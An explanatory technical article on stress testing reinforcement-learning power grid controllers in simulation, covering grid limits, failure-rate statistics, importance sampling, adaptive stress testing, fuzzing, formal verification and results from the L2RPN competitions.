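# Stress Testing Learned Power Grid Controllers in Simulation

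## How learned controllers and grid simulators work

An electric grid carries power from generators to consumers over lines that meet at substations. The transmission system operator, which runs the high-voltage part of the grid, monitors the equipment from a control room day and night and steps in when something comes close to its limits. Researchers have trained programs, called learned controllers, to do some of this work. A learned controller gets its rule for choosing actions from data or simulated experience, rather than from engineers as an ordinary controller does.

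Engineers can seldom predict how a learned controller will act in a new situation by reading the rule it learned, and they can't risk blacking out a real grid to find out. Instead, they stress test the controller by running it on a simulated grid, subjecting that grid to outages, storms, false measurements or attacks, and recording when and how the controller fails.

### Grid limits and the N-1 rule

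Operators must always balance generation with consumption, keep voltage within a safe range, and keep lines within their thermal limits, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025).

Grid frequency shows whether generation matches consumption. Alternating current in Europe cycles 50 times a second, and large generators turn in step with it. When consumption exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the frequency falls across the whole connected grid. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the EU's law on running transmission grids, sets the normal band for continental Europe at within 50 millihertz of the nominal value. After a large sudden loss of generation, the frequency may briefly deviate by up to 800 millihertz, but it must then settle within 200 millihertz of the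 nominal value. Operators have 15 minutes to make up the missing power.

Voltage is more local. Engineers quote it "per unit", as a fraction of its nominal value. The same regulation allows 0.90 to 1.05 on continental Europe's 300 to 400 kV equipment, which is 360 to 420 kV on a 400 kV line.

A power line has a thermal limit because current heats the metal, which makes the line sag towards the ground. Automatic protection or an operator will usually disconnect an overloaded line before the heat does permanent damage. Researchers express a line's loading as the power flowing through it divided by its limit, so a value above 1.0 is an overload.

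Equipment fails without warning, so the N-1 rule requires the grid to stay within its limits even after losing any single component. Operators check this by keeping a list of possible outages and simulating how each would affect the grid in its current state.

A small example shows what the rule protects against. Two equal parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, together deliver 150 MW to a city. Each carries 75 MW, a loading of 0.75, which is within its rating. Then one line trips, meaning that it disconnects automatically. Nobody can steer power down a chosen path, because physical laws determine how it spreads over the remaining lines. The surviving line now carries all 150 MW, and the controller must remove 50 MW from it before it trips too.

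To take 50 MW off the second line, the controller can redispatch, which means changing generators' output, such as by producing 50 MW less at the far end of the line and 50 MW more near the city. It can also switch other lines to open another route, if one exists, or disconnect 50 MW of customers. If it does none of these in time, the second line trips and its 150 MW shifts to any other lines that reach the city, which may then overload too. This is called a cascade, and it can turn a single fault into a large blackout.

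The starting position already broke a strict reading of the N-1 rule, which would limit the two lines to 100 MW in total so that either could carry the full flow alone. The European Commission's definition of a "normal state" is looser because it counts the remedial actions available to the operator. Carrying 150 MW is normal if a dependable action can remove 50 MW in time. Otherwise, the grid is in an "alert state", even with both lines at three quarters of their rating. Once a limit is broken, it is in an "emergency state". If a learned controller provides the remedial action, the grid's security depends partly on that controller, so its failure rate matters even on days when nothing trips.

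Controllers can also act before an outage. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) describes an agent that takes preventive actions to keep the grid N-1 secure and corrective actions once a violation appears.

### The jobs and their deadlines

Redispatch, which means paying generators to change their plans, is the most common remedy for overloaded lines in the wider literature. The learned controllers that van der Sar and colleagues survey rely mostly on topology actions instead, in which a controller switches lines or rearranges the connections inside a substation. A substation has more than one busbar, the heavy conductor to which lines, generators and loads attach. Moving some of them to another busbar splits the substation in two and changes where the power flows, at almost no cost.

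Controlling a grid is difficult because there are so many possible actions. The survey *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) counts 405 on a standard test grid with 14 substations, or 203 after removing duplicates, and about 65,000 on a grid with 36 substations. Most of this research uses Grid2Op, a simulation package from the French transmission system operator RTE, in which the controller makes a decision every five minutes.

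Voltage control works by adjusting generators' voltage settings, transformers and other equipment. In *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the agent picks a voltage setting between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit for each of five generators, to bring every voltage back into that range. Slow voltage drift of this kind usually leaves operators minutes to respond. The experiment does not track time, but the agent may try several actions in a row and receives a higher reward for needing fewer.

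Frequency control is much faster. The EU regulation requires the first reserves to be fully active within 30 seconds in continental Europe and, in the text as adopted, within 10 seconds in Great Britain. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) lists frequency control among the tasks researchers have given to learned controllers, along with voltage regulation, demand response and energy storage management.

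Emergency load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers to save the rest of the grid, also has to happen in seconds. It can be needed when a short circuit makes air-conditioner motors stall, because the stalled motors hold the voltage down for several seconds after protection has cleared the fault. The agent in *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes the voltage at monitored points and the percentage of load still connected, and decides how much more to shed. Utilities already use relays with fixed rules for this. In simulated cases, the learned scheme in *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yue and Wang, 2021) acted sooner and more effectively than such a relay.

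Whether a person can check the decision depends largely on the deadline. In Diao and colleagues' design, an operator verifies each action before it takes effect, which is practical when there are minutes to spare, but a controller with ten seconds has to act without that check.

### Reinforcement learning on a grid

Most of these controllers are trained with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions increase a numerical reward. At each step, the agent observes the state of the grid, typically including the flow on each line, the output of each generator, the demand at each substation and how the grid's components are connected. It then chooses an action, and the simulator computes the next state and returns a reward. The agent's policy is the mapping from its observations to its actions. An episode is one simulated run, from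 a starting state to a time limit or a grid failure.

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over an episode,

E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ the action, r the reward, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In deep RL, the usual kind today, a neural network represents the policy, and training adjusts the network's weights.

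The reward r has to include everything the designers want. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) sets the reward at each step to a constant minus the operating cost (energy lost in the lines plus the cost of redispatch), and to zero in a blackout. Zetto and colleagues compared six rewards for an agent that looks ahead through possible sequences of actions, keeping the grid and learning method the same. The agent lasted an average of 7,937 steps out of 8,064 with a reward that registered only survival, and 4,484, more than 40% fewer, with one that combined several objectives.

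Training can also produce an agent that does worse than doing nothing. In the same study, an agent trained with an older method, the deep Q-network, survived 89 steps on average, compared with 847 for an agent that took no action.

The controllers tested almost always combine a neural network with other components. Nearly all competition agents since 2019 leave the grid alone below a fixed threshold, as van der Sar and colleagues describe, and many reconnect tripped lines by a simple rule. Some also simulate the neural network's top few suggestions and use whichever works. A good score reflects the whole system, and it can be hard to tell how much the learned part contributed.

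### What simulators compute and leave out

The simplest simulators solve for steady-state power flow. They take each generator's output, each substation's demand and the arrangement of the lines, and calculate the voltages and flows at which power balances across the grid. A simulated day is a series of these snapshots, based on the assumption that the grid gets from each one to the next without trouble. Some versions use a linear approximation that also leaves out voltage limits. In the two-line example, a steady-state program would show 75 MW and then 150 MW on the surviving line, but not the electrical swing in between.

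This is enough for slow overloads and fast enough for training on millions of steps. Grid2Op works at this level. It also handles voltage and the balance between generation and demand itself, so an agent that survives a long episode has shown that it can manage line loading, but it has shown little about whether it can manage the other two limits.

For simulators that do follow motion, Lara, Henriquez-Auba and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Power Systems Time-domain Simulation Methods and Models*, describe two broad groups. Electromechanical simulators, which engineers also call RMS or phasor simulators, compute how generators speed up and slow down and how their controls respond. They treat the network of lines as if it settled instantly. The generators and other devices follow differential equations,

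dx/dt = F(x, v),

while the network only has to satisfy an algebraic balance at each moment,

0 = I(x, v) − Yv.

Here x is the state of the devices, v the voltages, I the currents the devices inject, and Y a matrix that describes the lines. The simplification causes little error when the system changes slowly. For generator swings at about 2 Hz, the error is around 3%. Lara and colleagues advise against using these models for anything faster than 10 Hz. Frequency control and most load shedding are well below that limit.

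Electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulators also compute the fast behaviour of the lines, in most software by tracing the actual waveforms of voltage and current. This takes more computing time. *PowerSimulationsDynamics.jl* (2023) includes an EMT run of a model grid with 144 buses (connection points) and a time step of 25 microseconds. At that time step, a single five-minute Grid2Op step would require 12 million simulation steps, which is far too slow for month-long training episodes.

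The choice between EMT and electromechanical simulation matters more as large rotating generators are replaced by solar plants, wind farms and batteries, which connect through inverters, electronic devices whose controls react within thousandths of a second. Bürgel, Valverde and Hug (2026), in *Comparative Assessment of Frequency Scans using EMT and RMS Models*, built the same three-bus grid in both kinds of simulator, with one inverter whose synchronising control they had deliberately tuned badly. When they lowered the inverter's voltage setting by 1%, the EMT simulation developed an unstable oscillation at about 190 Hz, while the electromechanical one remained stable. The study did not include a learned controller, but an agent that adjusts voltage settings could make the same change, and an electromechanical test would not reveal the instability.

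Co-simulation connects two or more simulators, which exchange results at set intervals. *Control-Layer Interpretation of Reactive Power Recovery Limits in EMT-RMS Model Benchmarking* (2026) cites a 2025 example from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory that linked the grid programs PSS/E, OpenDSS and PSCAD. Connecting a grid simulator to a communications network simulator adds late, lost and out-of-order messages. With a power-flow program alone, the agent gets complete and instant information about the grid, which no control room has.

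A digital twin is a simulation of a particular grid, updated with measurements from that grid. How well a digital twin can be calibrated is a separate problem. A hardware-in-the-loop test connects real devices, such as a relay or an inverter's control unit, to a grid simulated in real time.

### The five parts of a stress test

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives a general form for tests of this kind, which it also applies to cars and aircraft. A system operates in an environment. A series of disturbances x, with likelihood p(x), produces a history of the environment, f(x), and a safety property ψ separates acceptable histories from failures. Any report of a grid test should therefore state the controller, the simulator, the source of scenarios, the definition of failure, and the measure reported.

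| Part | Two-line example | Zetto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | A program that can redispatch, switch lines or shed load | An agent that searches ahead through topology actions |
| Simulator | Steady-state power flow | Grid2Op, with 14 substations and 20 lines |
| Source of scenarios | Loss of either line at 150 MW total flow | About 100 four-week sequences of demand and generation |
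| Definition of failure | The second line trips | A load or generator loses its connection |
| Measure reported | Share of runs in which the second line holds | Average survival time as a share of the full episode |

The competition rules that Grid2Op implements allow a line to run above its limit for a while, and even to trip, without ending the episode, whereas the EU regulation classifies the grid as being in an emergency state as soon as the first limit is broken. An agent could therefore finish every episode and still spend hours in conditions that a transmission system operator would have to treat as an emergency.

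Performance measures can also be misleading. Zetto and colleagues report 98.43% "survivability" for their best agent. This is the average survival time (7,937 of 8,064 steps) at the best point of each of four training runs, not the share of episodes completed. The average shortfall of 127 steps could result from the grid collapsing halfway through about 3% of episodes. Using each run's best point also inflates the result somewhat.

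A controller's score also needs a baseline for comparison. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (2025) trained an agent for 300 episodes and then ran it for 1,000 more. The agent brought a 118-bus grid through a series of failures in 97.8% of those 1,000 episodes, while running every generator at half its maximum power succeeded in 97.0%. The gap was wider on the smaller 14-bus grid, where the agent succeeded in 95.5% of episodes and the half-power baseline in 85.6%.

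Corso and colleagues also distinguish three aims of testing: finding any disturbance that causes a failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating how often failures happen. Only the third gives a failure rate, which is the probability that f(x) violates ψ when x is drawn from p(x), and it requires a believable p(x). A program that searches for the worst line to disconnect can prove that a blackout is possible without estimating how often one would occur.

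### Testing a controller and training it on hard cases

The same difficult scenarios can be used to train a controller or to test it. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) splits an agent into a policy and a learning algorithm that keeps updating it. During training, the learning algorithm is on so that the agent can learn from its failures. It should be off during a test so that the score measures the fixed policy that someone might install.

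Pan and colleagues used a learned attacker for both testing and training. They first trained a program to disconnect the lines whose loss would most harm a given agent's performance, and tested competition-winning agents against it. They then trained an agent further while the same program, no longer learning, kept attacking it, a method known as adversarial training. The agent improved, but a good score against an attacker it has trained against shows mainly that the training worked. Testing how an agent handles unfamiliar trouble requires attackers and outages that were left out of its training.

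Diao and colleagues' voltage experiments do not fully separate training from testing. The first two case studies plot the reward over 10,000 episodes while the agent is still learning. The third trains an agent and then runs it on 10,000 newly generated episodes, which is much closer to a real test. The agent still had a small chance of taking a random action during that run, and one such action caused a sudden drop in reward around episode 4,100. The training outages came from a list of four power lines, and the paper lists no others for the test, so the new episodes probably varied the demand more than the kind of failure.

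## What simulated tests can prove about rare failures

Suppose a learned controller blacks out part of a grid on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. A tester could easily run it for several thousand simulated days and see no blackouts. Elementary probability gives the number of days without a blackout needed to rule out such a failure rate.

### The rule of three

Let μ be the probability that the controller fails in one run, and assume that the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − μ)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nμ) when μ is small. For 95% confidence, the tester rejects every value of μ that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The boundary is

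e^(−nμ) = 0.05, so nμ = ln 20 ≈ 3, so μ ≤ 3/n.

If a controller runs for n independent simulated days without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its daily failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing at that confidence level that it fails on fewer than one day in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean days, or 82 simulated years. If one of the days has a failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim takes about 47,000 days.

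Finding a rare failure through random testing can take more episodes than training did. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid that had learned to stay on its feet and fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes, more than training had used, for a 95% chance of seeing it fall at least once. The researchers also compared 50 versions of the humanoid, saved at different points in training. By the end of the random tests, 36 had never fallen, so the tests could not show which of those was the most reliable.

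The runs also have to be independent, and consecutive days on a grid are not, because they share weather and demand. The benchmark that Zetto and colleagues used has about 100 four-week sequences. Completing all of them without a failure would only show that the controller fails in less than about 3% of four-week periods. One failure in 10,000 days is about 0.28% per four weeks, and showing that a controller fails less often than that would take roughly 1,070 independent, failure-free sequences.

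### Importance sampling

Most simulated days pass in quiet conditions that tell the tester little. In importance sampling, the tester draws scenarios from a different distribution, q, in which trouble is common, and then corrects the result. The estimate of the failure probability is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ F(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where F(x) is 1 if the controller fails in scenario x and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the scenario's real likelihood and q(x) its likelihood in the test. A failure in a scenario that the tester made 1,000 times too common counts for a thousandth of a failure.

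If a controller has a failure probability of μ = 0.0001 and q makes every failing scenario 1,000 times as common, 10% of runs fail. In 1,000 runs, the tester expects 100 failures. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, so the estimate is 100 × 0.001/1,000 = 0.0001, which equals μ. The number of failures varies between tests with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 9.5, so one standard error is about 9.5% of the estimate. With plain sampling, the relative error is about 1/√(nμ), so reaching 9.5% takes about 1.1 million runs. A plain test of 1,000 runs would most likely contain no failures.

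The gain is smaller in practice because nobody knows in advance which scenarios will fail. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict failures from each episode's starting conditions, using data from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, they needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 for a simulated racing car. The method relies on the finished agent failing in similar ways to the earlier versions.

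A badly chosen q can cause a test to miss some failures altogether. Suppose the controller in the example has a second weakness, unknown to the tester: it also fails on certain mild nights with high voltage, with a probability of 0.001 per day. The tester chose q to produce heavily loaded winter evenings, so those mild nights come up in only one run in a million. In 999 out of 1,000 such tests, none of the 1,000 runs includes one. The tester then reports a failure rate of 0.0001, give or take 9.5%, when the true rate is 0.0011, and has no sign of the error in the results. In the remaining test, a single high-voltage failure appears with a weight of 1,000 and pushes the estimate above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The estimator is still correct on average over all these tests, but a tester who runs only one will usually get an estimate that is far too low.

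If the sampling distribution q never produces some of the nights on which the controller could fail, the estimated failure probability will be wrong even on average. *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) therefore requires q(x) to be above zero wherever a failure can really occur, which it calls the coverage condition. Lipkis and Agogino tested the method on an aircraft that drifts in gusts on its way to a runway and takes no corrective action. They chose this simple problem because they could calculate the exact failure probability, 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. Plain sampling would need more than a trillion episodes, on average, to produce one failure. They trained a program for 25,000 episodes to find failures, then used what it had learned to sample 10 million more. Their estimate was 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, 19% too low, with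 a standard error of about 42% of the estimate.

They warn that when such a program has only partly learned where the failures are, its estimates are consistently too low, which makes the controller look safer than it is. Drawing some of the disturbances from the ordinary distribution reduces this error because it keeps the weights from growing without bound. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running plain sampling, which at worst doubles the computation.

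### Adaptive stress testing

The program that Lipkis and Agogino trained comes from adaptive stress testing, a method that researchers have used on aircraft collision avoidance systems and self-driving cars. Applied to a grid, it would work as follows:

1. The tester connects the controller to a simulator and writes a probability model of everything that can disturb the grid, such as line trips and swings in demand.
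2. At each step, a second program, the search agent, picks the disturbance instead of leaving it to chance.
3. The search agent receives a reward of log p(x | s), the logarithm of the probability of disturbance x in state s. This is a negative number, and it is lower for less likely disturbances.
4. If the controller fails, the search agent gets a bonus. If the episode ends without a failure, it gets a penalty, which is larger the further the grid stayed from failing.
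5. Over many episodes, the search agent learns to increase its total reward, and the tester receives the highest-scoring sequences that led to failure.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely path to failure gets the highest score. Suppose that in any hour a line trip has a probability of 0.001 and a demand surge has a probability of 0.05, and that the controller fails after either two trips or one trip and two surges. Ignoring the quiet hours, two trips score 2 × ln 0.001 = −13.8, while one trip and two surges score −6.9 − 6.0 = −12.9, so the search agent will settle on the trip with two surges. Pan and colleagues trained their attacker only to do the most harm, so it was not rewarded for choosing likely outages.

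The true failure probability is the sum of the likelihoods of all paths that end in failure, so the likelihood of the one path that the search finds understates it. The path in the example has a likelihood of 2.5 in a million, but the surges could come an hour earlier or later and cause the same failure. Lipkis and Agogino warn that people can easily misread these very small numbers as a sign of exceptionally low risk. The top results also tend to be minor variations of one failure. Lipkis and Agogino's extension estimates the failure probability by using the trained search agent to choose q for importance sampling.

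Chertkov, Pan and Stepanov took a similar approach earlier, without learned controllers, in *Predicting Failures in Power Grids* (2010). They searched for the most probable demand patterns that would overload a grid, using models of Guam's power system and a standard test grid. When the grid started out healthy, the most likely failures came from unusual demand at only a few substations.

### Search-based testing and fuzzing

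Search-based testing can work without the probability model. The tester scores each scenario by how close it brings the controller to failure, for example by the highest line loading, and a program alters the scenarios to raise the score. Fuzzing, which comes from software testing, typically starts with a set of scenarios, changes them at random and runs the altered versions. It keeps those that led to poor or unfamiliar behaviour and changes them again.

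*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzing methods with random testing. Each method ran for 12 hours on each of three tasks: driving a car up a hill, controlling a two-legged robot, and driving in a simulated city. None of the tasks involves a power grid, but the methods need little more than a simulator, so a tester could apply them to a grid controller.

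On the robot, the best fuzzer, MDPFuzz, found 11,945 distinct crashes. Random testing found 8,026, more than any of the other four fuzzers. Random testing did worse against the fuzzers in the driving simulator, where a scenario has 66 settings. It found 157 crashes, and three fuzzers found more, including MDPFuzz with 291. A grid scenario is closer to the driving case because it has many settings, including demand at every substation and the status of every line.

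Many crashes can come from a single weakness. The driving crashes that MDPFuzz found fell into only two groups of similar behaviour, while those from random testing fell into about six on average. Different methods also produced crashes from scenarios that hardly overlapped, so a tester who uses one fuzzer and fixes everything it finds has probably missed many failures.

These crash counts do not give a failure rate, because the fuzzers' figures depend on how each one searches. In a separate random test, the robot had failed in 1.6% of episodes. Random testing in the comparison gave a similar figure, with crashes in 1.8% of runs, while the fuzzers' figures for the same robot ranged from 1.0% to 5.6%.

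Some scenarios are also impossible to survive, such as a demand that no arrangement of the grid could serve. Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, more robust agent completed the same scenario. Grid testers could copy this cautious rule, although it discards any failure that both agents share.

| Method | What the tester gets | Does it estimate a failure rate? | What it means if no failure turns up |
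|---|---|---|---|
| Random runs | The share of runs that failed | Yes | The rate is probably below 3/n |
| Importance sampling | A weighted share of runs that failed | Yes, if q covers every way of failing | Possibly that q was a poor choice |
| Adaptive stress testing | The likeliest failures found | Only with importance sampling added | The search found nothing |
| Fuzzing and other search | Examples of failures | No | The search found nothing |
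| Formal verification | A proof, a counterexample or no answer | No | With a proof, that no input in the stated range breaks the rule |

### Formal verification

Formal verification replaces sampling with a proof about every input in a continuous range. In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) were, to their knowledge, the first to do this for neural networks in power systems. Their networks classified a planned pattern of generation as safe or unsafe, mostly by whether the grid would meet the N-1 rule, but did not control the grid.

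The proof works because each neuron in these networks outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A yes-or-no variable can record which case applies, and once all these variables have values, the network is linear. An optimisation program then searches for the smallest change in the inputs that would alter the classification, ruling out many combinations of values at a time. If the smallest such change is 5%, no change under 5% can alter the classification.

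The networks had three layers of 50 neurons for grids with 9 and 14 buses and four layers of 100 for a grid with 162. For the largest grid, with demand fixed, a proof showed that the network classifies any pattern as unsafe if all generators and wind farms stay below 65.2% of their range. The correct threshold was 66.2%. The proof took less than a minute once 80% of the network's weights were set to zero. For the full network, the program had found no solution after 50 minutes.

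Such a proof covers only the network's output, which may be wrong about the grid. On the 9-bus grid, one network was proven to classify every input up to 32.7% of its range as safe, but the truly safe region ended at about 31.7%. The 14-bus network was 99.8% accurate on test data, yet changing each input by 0.5% of its range made it misclassify a safe point as unsafe.

Later work has moved closer to control. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, verified networks that calculate generator settings from the demand at each bus, on grids with up to 793 buses. They computed an upper bound on how badly the networks could break a limit for any demand between 60% and 100% of nominal, rather than proving that the networks never break one.

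On the 793-bus grid, the worst voltage violation among 5,000 test samples for one network was 0.01 per unit, while the proven bound was 53. A similar network trained to keep the bound low had a bound of 0.35 and a worst sampled violation of 0.05, so its true worst case lies between those two values. Some of the gap comes from approximations in the method and limits on computing time. Even so, 0.35 is a very weak guarantee when the EU's permitted voltage range for 300 to 400 kV equipment is only 0.15 wide. On the 57-bus grid, however, one network was proven never to overload a line.

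All of these proofs concern a single decision. Each action affects the situations the agent faces later, so a series of individually acceptable decisions can end in a blackout. For this reason, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) concludes that verifying such agents requires going beyond ordinary neural network verification. *Closing the Loop* (2026) lists what a closed-loop problem has to specify, including the starting states, the system's equations, the permitted disturbances, the time horizon and the unsafe states at each step. A proof then has to cover every path the system could take, and with a decision every five minutes, each month-long path has more than 8,000 steps.

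A barrier certificate avoids the need to follow every path. It is a function B(x) of the system's state that is below a threshold in every starting state and above it in every unsafe state, and no step can raise it from below the threshold to above it. If such a function exists, the system can never reach an unsafe state.

In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) trained neural networks as barrier certificates for very large systems, sometimes together with a controller. Their largest example, with 13,659 states, took 13 minutes and 13,666 simulator queries, while two competing methods ran out of time or memory.

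The method is this fast because it assumes the system is monotone, meaning that raising any state or input never lowers any part of the next state. It can then divide the possible states into boxes and check each box only at its corners. The example borrows its layout from a European grid model, but the system is a network of simple coupled oscillators, which is unsafe when any oscillator's angle exceeds a threshold. The theory also requires that raising a state never makes an unsafe system safe. Voltage limits don't directly meet this requirement, since voltage can be too low as well as too high, and opening a line lowers some flows while raising others. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but they did not do this for a grid with line switching.

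Other work on power systems is more realistic but smaller or less complete. According to *Power System CBFs* (2026), researchers have verified voltage limits and stability on a 30-bus grid without simplifying the model, and have separately used a neural barrier certificate to filter an RL controller's actions. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) relies on sampling for medium-sized systems because formal verification is computationally demanding, and calls their guarantee "almost assured", which is not a proof. None of these results covers a trained agent that switches lines on a large grid through weeks of changing demand.

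### From "passed in simulation" to "safe"

Completing 30,000 simulated days without a failure supports a claim about the real grid only if the scenarios occur about as often as they do in reality, the simulator responds as the grid would, and the deployed controller is the one that passed.

The effect of wrong scenario probabilities can be put in a formula. Let k be the largest factor by which the simulator understates the likelihood of any scenario it generates, and m the share of real days of a kind that it never generates. Then, if the simulator is otherwise accurate,

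μ(real) ≤ k × μ(simulated) + m.

If a controller runs for 30,000 simulated days without a failure, its failure rate in simulation is at most 0.0001 per day, with 95% confidence. The rate on the real grid could be higher because the simulator may underestimate the probability of some conditions, by up to a factor k, and leave out others that occur on a fraction m of real days. If k is 5 and m is one day in 1,000, the bound for the real grid is 5 × 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0015, or about one failure in 670 days. The factor k can be large when a simulator treats line outages as independent, because a single storm can cause several. If testers later learn better probabilities, they can reduce k by reweighting the old runs with the importance sampling formula, but reducing m requires simulating new scenarios.

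More runs do not help if the simulator's physics is wrong. A tester with only an electromechanical simulator could simulate 30 million days of Bürgel and colleagues' inverter case and never see the unstable oscillation. Proofs have the same weakness because they apply only to the model's equations.

In *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024) used a simple mathematical model to design a controller that would keep a pendulum's angle between 0 and 0.2 radians. When they ran the controller in a more detailed physics simulator, the pendulum left that range. They then calculated a bound on how far the two models could differ and designed a second controller that allowed for the difference. It kept the pendulum in range, but from a smaller set of starting positions. The guarantee covers only the detailed simulator, which they assume is close to reality. To extend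 such a guarantee to a real grid, someone would have to measure how far the simulator differs from the grid.

A controller's count of failure-free days restarts at zero whenever the controller changes, whether it keeps learning in service or engineers retrain it after a failed test. Testing many versions also raises the chance that an unreliable one passes. A controller that fails on an average of one day in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing the 30,000-day test. If a team tests 50 such versions on separate sets of scenarios, the chance that at least one passes is about 92%. To keep that chance at 5%, the team would have to require about 69,000 failure-free days from each version.

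Retraining on discovered failures is still worthwhile. Kang and colleagues retrained agents on the crashes each fuzzer found, and in most cases the agents became more robust. They also set aside 1,000 random scenarios to check whether retraining had introduced new faults. This check is sensible, but by the rule of three, even passing all of them only bounds the new version's failure rate at 0.3%.

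## Benchmark tests with line outages and unfamiliar operating conditions

Researchers can compare learned controllers fairly only if they test them on the same grid, with the same outages and definition of failure. Grid2Op makes this possible. Many of its test grids come from Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions that RTE and its partners have run since 2019.

### One step in Grid2Op

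CodaLab's *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (2020), the official page for one of the contests, sets out the rules, under which each five-minute step goes as follows:

1. The agent observes the whole grid, including how long any line has been out of service.
2. It can simulate an action on the current state of the grid before committing to it, but it can't see coming outages or the exact future demand.
3. It chooses an action, which may change at most one substation and the status of one line. It must then leave that equipment alone for three steps. Grid2Op treats an action that breaks these rules as no action at all.
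4. If the test includes an opponent, the opponent may disconnect a line.
5. A power-flow program calculates the flow on every line.
6. Grid2Op immediately disconnects any line loaded above 200% of its limit, and also any line that stays above 100% for more than two steps. This can start a cascade.
7. The episode ends if any customers lose supply, if more than one power plant disconnects, or if the grid splits into separate parts. Otherwise, the next step begins with new demand and generation.

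In the two-line example, the remaining line is at 150% of its limit, so the agent would have about ten minutes to relieve it. If the line were above 200%, it would trip within the same step, before the agent could act.

### The 2020 robustness track

*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 contest, in which more than 300 people took part. The robustness track used a grid with 36 substations and 59 lines, taken from a standard test grid with 118 substations. Participants could train on hundreds of years of simulated demand and generation. The organisers then ran each team's last submission on 24 hidden weeks, two from each month, with 2,016 steps per week.

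*Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) describes an opponent that disconnected one line a day, at a random time, for four hours. It chose from a fixed list of ten lines, favouring those carrying more than their usual load. All ten were also sometimes out of service for maintenance, so agents had experience of running the grid without them.

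The organisers gave participants this opponent to train against, so the hidden weeks tested agents on new demand and generation but on a familiar kind of outage. Tests with this opponent could not show whether an agent would fail after losing one of the other 49 lines.

The score for each week was −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as an agent that does nothing, and 80 for completing the week. Agents could earn up to 20 more points by reducing operating costs, but none earned any.

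A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won with an average score of 59.26, ahead of Huawei with 46.89 and State Grid of China with 44.62. The organisers' baseline, an expert system that did not learn, scored about 25, and around 15 participants beat it. The fifth-placed entry, which scored 41.38, did not learn either. It simulated a short, ordered list of switching actions and used an optimisation program for redispatch.

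Omnes and colleagues reran several agents on this contest and on an earlier one from 2020 that had no opponent:

| Agent | Had the opponent for training | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Yes | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| Huawei | Yes | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| State Grid of China | Yes | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| Top entry from the earlier contest | No | 58.21 | 19.10 |
| Simple rule that reconnects lines | Does not learn | 25.75 | 10.76 |

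The agent from the earlier contest scored two thirds lower against the opponent. This suggests that agents need to train on outages to handle them well, although Omnes and colleagues caution that they had only one strong agent of this kind.

Huawei's agent scored 5.5 points more in the rerun than in the official test, which suggests how much scores can vary. The difference is as large as the gap between second and fifth place, and the random timing of the attacks could explain some of it. Twenty-four weeks is also a small sample. Even if an agent never failed in the test, we could conclude only that it fails in fewer than about 12% of such weeks.

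Some agents scored well without keeping the grid N-1 secure. Omnes and colleagues ran the agents through the 24 weeks without the opponent. At every step, they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines and checked whether anything would overload before the agent could respond. Baidu's agent did best almost throughout. The agents from Huawei and State Grid of China did about as well as the rule that reconnects lines, so their high scores probably came from repairing the damage after an outage. Under the EU's definition of a normal state, relying on repair is acceptable only if the repair is dependable.

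### How the agents failed

There were nine weeks, out of 24, that no agent completed. Almost all were in winter, when demand was high. Marot and colleagues examined the state of the grid when the agents failed and judged that four of these weeks were still manageable with switching alone. Three more would have needed redispatch as well. The last two looked nearly impossible without load shedding or voltage control, which were not available in the contest.

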